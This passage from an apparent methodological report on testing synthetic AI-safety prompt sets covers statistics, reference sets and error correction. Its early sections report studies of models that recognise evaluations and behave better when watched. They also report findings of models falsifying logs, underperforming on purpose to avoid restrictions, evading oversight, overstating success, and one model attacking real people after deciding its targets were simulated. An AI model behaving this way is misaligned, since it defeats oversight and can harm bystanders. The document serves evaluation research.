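Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also used two monitors to search the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while answering. One looked for signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the task.

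| Source of conversations | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

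Replayed conversations were close to live traffic on all three measures. The copy correctly identified the traditional tests almost every time, mostly from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mislabelled live traffic as a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first measure shows only whether the model can recognize a test when asked. On AIME, the copy identified nearly all the conversations as tests, but GPT-5.2 had reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.46% of them.

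None of these tests was a synthetic set designed to resemble ordinary messages, so the table cannot show how often a model would recognise one. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions are closer to such a set, because they combined real requests with invented command results. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more than 12 times as often in the simulated sessions as in the original ones.

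Newer models may be more likely to notice that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Considering this possibility is weaker than concluding it is true, and the test and measure differ from those used for GPT-5.2.

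Part of the increase may come from training unrelated to alignment. OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that o3's stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during capability training that included no alignment tests.

The rates sometimes fall. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A lower figure may only mean that the model writes down less often that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

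### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The most direct way to check is to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see if its behaviour changes.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for the deception-testing company Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. If that is right, a recognisable test makes a model look safer than it is.

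A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models suggests the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added one sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the limit were 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass only with the extra sentence. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both versions, but the gap doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

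Awareness could also affect a ranking. Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, about 30%. But peralice had the impression that the two models lie, exaggerate their results and exploit weak grading about equally often. A buyer who saw only the trap results would probably overestimate the difference between them.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. The true purpose and a false one moved its success rate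 substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

These results do not necessarily conflict. peralice told Fable that it was in a test and that the test measured behaviour, which revealed some of the test's purpose. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it infers the evaluator wants than on whether it detects the test.

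Evidence from o3 also argues against assuming a direction. OpenAI compared a version from late in the capability training with the released model on two tests:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Metagaming and misbehaviour both fell on one test and both rose on the other. Training also changed many other things about the model in between, so this does not show that either caused the other. On a third test, metagaming increased during the capability training, with no significant net change in misbehaviour.

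For Mythos 5.2, the size and direction of the effect of evaluation awareness are unknown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can adjust a failure rate to account for awareness.

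An evaluator can at least measure how often a model recognises the synthetic and reference sets as tests. If the rates are equal, this awareness is less likely to explain a difference in results. But two recognisable sets can give matching results that don't reflect how the model behaves in real use, which is a reason to prefer replayed conversations as the reference.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat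 bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. A failure on a synthetic prompt therefore still counts as evidence, although it may not show how often the same failure would happen in real use.

### Attackers choose their own prompts

People attacking a chatbot look for whatever works and change tactics when it stops working, whereas the people in a cancer registry do not change their behavior to thwart researchers.

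A failure rate is a weighted sum over types of prompt, and attackers can choose the weights. Take two invented models and three types of prompt:

| | Share of ordinary use | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60% | 1% | 3% |
| Story | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Coded message | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| **Ordinary use** | | **1.3%** | **3.0%** |
| **Attacker who knows the weak point** | | **30%** | **5%** |

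Model A is safer in ordinary use, but model B is much safer against a competent attacker. A synthetic set that matched ordinary use perfectly would rank the two models correctly there but would not measure how they compare against such an attacker.

Adding more coded messages helps only until the developer fixes that weakness. Attackers then move on, perhaps to a type of prompt that nobody has included in the set. A set that exactly reproduced last year's attacks might consist largely of attacks that no longer work. Live red-teaming handles this problem better because the testers can adapt too. Their results also show how much effort it takes to make the model fail, which is more useful to know.

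Most harm does not require a determined attacker, however. People make harmful requests without much planning, and models cause damage that nobody asked for. These events have frequencies that evaluators can measure. Williams and colleagues give the rates of unsafe ChatGPT replies for four successive models, per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
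| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rates for self-harm and violence stayed within a factor of two, while the rate for extremism varied much more. Both the models and the users' requests changed over this period, so the rates alone don't show how stable the requests were.

Coding agents can cause harm that users did not ask for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about 2%. If the sessions were a random sample, each rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. But they came from a public collection and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so another organisation's rates could be quite different.

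Ordinary use changes too. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events and seasonal patterns. But ordinary users are not reacting to the evaluation, so an evaluator can keep up by collecting a more recent sample. That does not work against attackers, who may change their methods in response to the developer's latest fix.

### Rare failures and stress tests

Many safety verdicts depend on failures that are both rare and severe. A representative sample of ordinary size will usually miss them, and even a very large one may. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They wanted to be 95% sure of catching every sufficiently common kind, allowing for up to ten such kinds. Each kind therefore needed a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, which requires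 about 20 expected appearances. They could be this confident only about misbehaviour that occurs at least once in about 35,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in a million replies would have only an even chance of appearing in the sample at all.

A generator can make this worse by dropping rare cases, as happened to the few patients with obesity in the study of blood thinners. A prompt generator likewise has few strange requests to learn from, such as a long, confused message in two languages, and may write more typical ones instead. Filters for invalid or off-topic prompts could then remove some of the unusual ones that remain.

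This is partly why some tests are deliberately unrepresentative. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will ever help someone make a nerve agent needs only one clear example, however many real users ask. A set of 1,000 prompts about nerve agents would do badly on a re-run test because its failure rate would be very different from the rate in ordinary use, but it was never meant to estimate that rate. It is fairer to judge the set by whether it finds serious failures that other tests miss and whether other testers can reproduce them.

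Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for this purpose, even though their own method depends on representative conversations. The failure rate in a stress test is a poor forecast of the failure rate in ordinary use, and a low failure rate in ordinary use is an equally poor guide to how a model would do in a stress test.

### Ten models are a small sample

The health re-runs began with published, usually peer-reviewed findings, often based on data from thousands of people. A safety ranking may cover ten models, and developers soon replace them. For example, OpenAI released the four models in the table above between August 2025 and March 2026.

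Safety claims can also be hard to interpret precisely, since many appear only in developers' own reports. cheema found Anthropic's wording on Mythos 5.2 too confusing to tell how common evaluation awareness was in the audit. An evaluator cannot turn such a claim into a finding that is clearly true or false. Some health papers are also too vague to reproduce in full.

The small number of models makes any rank correlation very uncertain. For Spearman's rho, a standard approximation first converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical:

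z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

standard error of z = √((1 + r²/2) ÷ (number of models − 3))

For a correlation of 0.8 over ten models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.43. The 95% confidence interval for z runs from 0.25 to 1.95, which converts back to correlations of 0.24 and 0.96. Other values follow in the same way:

| Observed correlation | 10 models | 24 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
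| 0.6 | −0.11 to 0.90 | 0.22 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with anything from little agreement to near-perfect agreement, and a correlation of 0.6 does not rule out zero. The problem is worse with five models, where two random rankings have a correlation of 0.6 or more about 17.5% of the time.

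These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the models as independent draws from all the models an evaluator cares about, but models from one developer tend to behave alike, so ten models from three developers provide less information than ten unrelated ones. A single family can change a correlation considerably, as the five Qwen models did on aiXamine.

Adding prompts does not solve this problem, although it makes the estimate of each model's failure rate more precise, just as adding patients makes a health estimate more precise. If one model fails on 2% of 12,000 prompts and another on 3%, the difference of one percentage point has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 points. That result can be as secure as many health findings, at least for those two models on that kind of prompt. But results from ten models cannot establish that the synthetic set will rank the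 next ten correctly.

An evaluator can easily add older or smaller models, and with 24 models the intervals are noticeably narrower. But if the added models are obviously less safe than the rest, almost any set of prompts will rank them last, which raises the correlation even if the set cannot distinguish between the leading models.

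## How to run the test on a synthetic safety set

An evaluator has to make most of the decisions in this test before generating any synthetic prompts. For example, suppose six invented models, A to F, fail on 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 2.6%, 4.0% and 7.0% of 2,000 real safety prompts, and a model passes if its failure rate is below 2%. The evaluator wants to know whether synthetic prompts would lead to the same conclusions about these models.

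### Fix the reference set and the judge

The right reference set depends on what the synthetic set will replace. An evaluator who wants to estimate failures in ordinary use needs a random sample of recent conversations. One who wants to save the cost of a human red team needs prompts that red-teamers wrote.

The evaluator then splits the real prompts at random, gives one part to the generator, and keeps the other for the comparison. Without this split, the generator could do well just by rewording the prompts its output will be compared with.

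Changing the judge can reverse a verdict, so the same judge has to grade both sets with the same instructions, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. People should also check a sample of responses from each set. If the judge misses more failures on tidy synthetic prompts than on messy real ones, the resulting difference between the sets will look like a fault in the generator.

### Write down the findings and the acceptable error

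Each finding should be a statement that the results make true or false:

- **Ranking:** model A fails less often than model C.
- **Threshold:** model E fails on more than 2% of prompts.
- **Subgroup:** model A fails less often than model C on prompts about self-harm.
- **Rate:** model E's synthetic failure rate is close to its real one.

The last of these needs a definition of "close". Rosenblatt and colleagues set a tolerance for each finding, such as 0.01 when comparing two proportions. For rare failures, a tolerance set as a ratio is more useful than a fixed difference, because an error of half a percentage point hardly matters when the real rate is 20% but doubles a rate of 0.5%.

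Factors cause trouble when a model has no failures, because nothing can be a multiple of zero. Williams and colleagues get around this by adding half a failure to every count:

adjusted rate = (failures + ½) ÷ (prompts + 1)

With this adjustment, no failures in 2,000 prompts becomes a rate of 0.025%.

Evaluators should not treat "no significant difference" as agreement, because results from two small sets can differ greatly without the difference being statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance. Two rates match only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within those bounds.

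The acceptable error depends on who will use the results. A buyer comparing chatbots might accept a set that gets nine rankings in ten right. A regulator might reject a set that passes even one dangerous model, but tolerate one that fails a few safe models. The evaluator should publish the findings and tolerances with a date before generating any prompts, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

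### Drop findings that the real prompts cannot settle

Even real prompts leave some questions open. The standard error of a failure rate is:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of prompts)

The 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Model | Failures in 2,000 | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval | Verdict at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.2–0.8% | Pass |
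| B | 20 | 1.0% | 0.22 | 0.6–1.4% | Pass |
| C | 24 | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.7–1.7% | Pass |
| D | 52 | 2.6% | 0.36 | 1.9–3.3% | Undecided |
| E | 80 | 4.0% | 0.44 | 3.1–4.9% | Fail |
| F | 140 | 7.0% | 0.57 | 5.9–8.1% | Fail |

Five of the six verdicts are clear. D's interval includes 2%, so its verdict drops out of the test.

To compare two models, the evaluator combines their standard errors. For A and B, the combined standard error is √(0.16² + 0.22²) = 0.27 percentage points. Their scores differ by 0.5 points, or 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed to separate them. B and C are even closer. The other 13 of the 15 pairs can be separated.

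This calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired analysis is usually better at separating models because it looks only at the prompts on which they differ. Suppose A and B both fail on six of the same prompts. A then fails alone on 4 prompts and B fails alone on 14, which gives:

paired standard error = √(4 + 14 − (14 − 4)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000 = 0.21 percentage points

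The same gap is now 2.4 standard errors, so the evaluator can keep the finding that A is safer than B.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models, the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Averaging several answers to each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, where an unpaired comparison can detect a difference as small as about 11 percentage points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one with averaging 2 to 4.

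An evaluator can also use Kotawala's stricter standard, which requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, large enough that a test of the same size would detect it 80% of the time. Eleven of the 40 leaderboard comparisons fell short of that. In the example, this standard would remove two more pairs, A with C and D with E.

All these standard errors are too small if the set contains several versions of the same request, because a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to account for this. The evaluator can resample the real prompts in the same way to find the highest parity a synthetic set could be expected to reach.

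### Generate ten sets and add held-out models

The evaluator should generate at least ten synthetic sets, each the same size as the reference set, and rerun the whole process for each one, including any filtering. A ranking reversal in only one set may be due to chance, but a reversal in every set is almost certainly caused by the generator.

The six models then answer every set, along with held-out models that played no part in writing, filtering or adjusting the prompts. The held-out models should include the newest models available and at least one from the generator's own family. They also need results on the real prompts for comparison.

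Now suppose the generator's prompts are milder than real ones, and every model's failure rate falls to 0.45 times its real value. The table shows the expected results for one set and for ten sets pooled.

| Model | Real rate | Synthetic rate | Standard error, 2,000 prompts | Standard error, 20,000 prompts | 95% interval, 20,000 prompts | Synthetic verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.23% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.16–0.29% | Pass |
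| B | 1.0% | 0.45% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.36–0.54% | Pass |
| C | 1.2% | 0.54% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.44–0.64% | Pass |
| D | 2.6% | 1.17% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.02–1.32% | Pass |
| E | 4.0% | 1.80% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.62–1.98% | Pass |
| F | 7.0% | 3.15% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 2.91–3.39% | Fail |

The models are still in the right order, but E now passes, although its real failure rate is twice the limit. With 2,000 synthetic prompts, E's interval would run from about 1.2% to 2.4%, and a careful evaluator would call the verdict undecided. Adding prompts reduces random error but not bias, so with 20,000 the whole interval is below 2% and the wrong verdict looks statistically secure.

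If the generator learned from 2,000 real prompts, the combining rule that El Emam and colleagues use would again widen E's interval to about 1.2–2.4%, still far below the true rate of 4.0%.

### Report each type of finding separately

The pooled synthetic prompts reproduce all 13 settled rankings and four of the five settled verdicts. The one error is that an unsafe model passes, which a combined score of 17 out of 18 (94%) would hide.

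Parity for each finding shows the problem more clearly. Only about one in five sets of 2,000 prompts would show E failing on more than 2% of them, so parity for that finding is about 0.2. Parity for "F fails more often than A" would be close to 1.

The evaluator should also compare the rates directly. Zhu and colleagues measure spread by dividing the standard deviation of the generated scores by that of the real scores. Here the result is 0.45, so the models' rates are less than half as spread out on the synthetic set as on the real one. The average synthetic rate is also 1.5 percentage points lower than the average real rate.

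Results for held-out models should have their own column, because they are the best available guide to how well the set will work on the next model. Each subgroup with enough real failures to support a conclusion should also have its own results.

### Who can run the test when the prompts are private

A developer can run the whole test on its own users' conversations and publish only the totals. Sheahan and Carroll did this at OpenAI when they compared public chats with private ones, and they urge other developers to check public datasets the same way. Once a developer publishes this comparison, outside evaluators can use the public set with some idea of its errors.

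An outside evaluator could also write the findings, the code and the synthetic prompts, and have the developer run the code on the private conversations. Researchers who use England's synthetic cancer data already work this way. The developer would return only the number of failures for each model and type of prompt. Since the developer has an interest in the outcome, the evaluator should publish the findings before the developer runs the code. Ideally, an independent body with access to the data should repeat the analysis.

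Neither arrangement makes it easy to rank models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll point out that developers cannot share private conversations with each other, so OpenAI cannot send its users' prompts to a competitor's model. Ranking models across companies therefore requires a reference set of prompts that people have agreed to make public. A developer can still use private prompts to check verdicts on its own models.

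### Correct the rates with a small real sample

An evaluator with many cheap results and a few expensive ones can combine them. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, and Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a version for averages and rates:

corrected rate = expensive rate on the small sample + λ × (cheap rate on the large sample − cheap rate on the small sample)

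In most model evaluations, the expensive results are verdicts from experts, who check a small sample, and the cheap ones are from an AI judge, which grades everything. The term in brackets shows whether the small sample happened to be easier or harder than the rest. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much to adjust for this. If λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the cheap results, and if it is 1, the evaluator uses them in full. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected rate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

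Merad and colleagues tried this on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, in which experts had marked each assistant's behaviour as safe or risky. The experts marked about 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while the AI judge marked about 65.5%. The researchers then hid all but 100 of the experts' verdicts and repeated this 1,000 times with different samples. Confidence intervals based on the judge alone missed the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it as often as they should, and were as narrow as if the experts had checked 143 to 157 conversations.

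The method depends on several assumptions:

- Both samples come at random from the same population.
- Nobody has trained or adjusted the judge on these samples.
- The evaluator does not choose which responses to check on the basis of earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind need this condition, though some newer ones relax it.
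- The small sample is large enough. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 expert verdicts, or a bootstrap method for smaller samples.

Fifty prompts are far too few to measure rare failures. About half of the conversations in their study were risky, but a model that fails on 4% of prompts would fail on only about two of the 50.

The first assumption is the main obstacle for synthetic prompts, because they do not come from the same population as real ones. Experts can correct the judge's mistakes on synthetic prompts, but the result will still be the failure rate on synthetic prompts. In the six-model example, model E's rate would still be 1.8% even if every verdict were correct.

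Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, suggest a way around this. They generate each synthetic text from one real text, so that the two are linked. An evaluator could do the same with prompts. Suppose a data holder picks 20,500 real prompts at random and has a language model write one synthetic version of each. Model E answers all the synthetic versions but only 500 of the real prompts:

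| | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 real prompts | 21 | 4.2% |
| Synthetic versions of those 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| The other 20,000 synthetic prompts | 360 | 1.8% |

The synthetic versions of the 500 prompts produced a slightly higher failure rate than the rest, which suggests those 500 were a little harder than average. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 4.2% + (1.8% − 2.0%) = 4.0%.

If eight of the ten failures on the synthetic versions match failures on the original prompts, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points, compared with 0.90 using the 500 real prompts alone. The 95% interval is 2.5–5.5%, so E clearly fails. Adding the synthetic prompts gives about the same precision as testing on 670 real prompts, which is useful but doesn't replace the need for real data.

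Generating more synthetic prompts would barely improve this result, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 500 real ones. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also has two parts, one that shrinks as the judge grades more responses and one that shrinks only as people check more of them. If failures on the synthetic versions were unrelated to failures on the originals, the best λ would be close to 0, and the synthetic prompts would add nothing.

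Byun and colleagues used a more complex estimator that sets the weights automatically. They tested it on social-science questions, such as how expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of a request. When few texts had human labels, the estimator cut the mean squared error by more than half. Its guarantees hold only for large samples, and safety failures are usually much rarer than the outcomes they studied.

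A correction that works overall can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study of simulated survey answers in which one correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. An evaluator who needs an accurate rate for self-harm prompts should therefore correct that rate separately, using real prompts about self-harm.

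### Find the cause of a failed test

Before attributing disagreements to the generator, the evaluator should check the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no real difference to find. The equivalent here is to split the real prompts in half at random and treat one half as synthetic. If the halves disagree more often than expected by chance, there is a mistake in the code or the statistics.

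After that, the pattern of errors suggests where to look:

| What went wrong | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| All rates shifted, order intact | Prompts are too mild or too harsh, or models recognise them as tests | Compare rates within each type of prompt |
| Order scrambled | The mix of prompts is wrong, the wording favours some models, or the models are too close | See whether all ten sets give the same wrong order |
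| One subgroup wrong | The generator had few real examples of that type | Read the real and synthetic prompts side by side |
| Held-out models wrong | The prompts fit the models used to build the set | Rebuild the set without using any model's results |

A uniform shift is the easiest error to repair. In the six-model example, dividing every synthetic rate by 0.45 gives the real rate. If the factor varies between models, as it did for the self-harm prompts discussed earlier, the evaluator needs a real sample for each model.

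If the synthetic prompts rank the models in a different order from the real ones, the evaluator can reweight them to match the real mix. If that restores the order, the mix caused the difference. If it doesn't, the synthetic prompts probably differ from real ones of the same type. Tigre and Souto make a similar distinction for simulated consumers, where a panel may contain the wrong people or give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can fix only the first problem. For the second, the evaluator can try a generator from another developer to see whether the first one's style favours certain models.

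If there is an error in one subgroup, such as prompts about self-harm, the evaluator usually needs more real examples. The judge may also grade responses on that subject poorly, which people can check by grading some of them themselves. If real examples are unavailable, the evaluator cannot check the subgroup and should leave it out of the results.

Errors on held-out models often come from filtering. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts that best separate six known models may be selecting for those models' peculiarities. After rebuilding the set, the evaluator needs new held-out models, because the old ones have influenced its design. If the errors come from a new kind of failure instead, the real prompts that trigger it will show what kind of request the synthetic set lacks.
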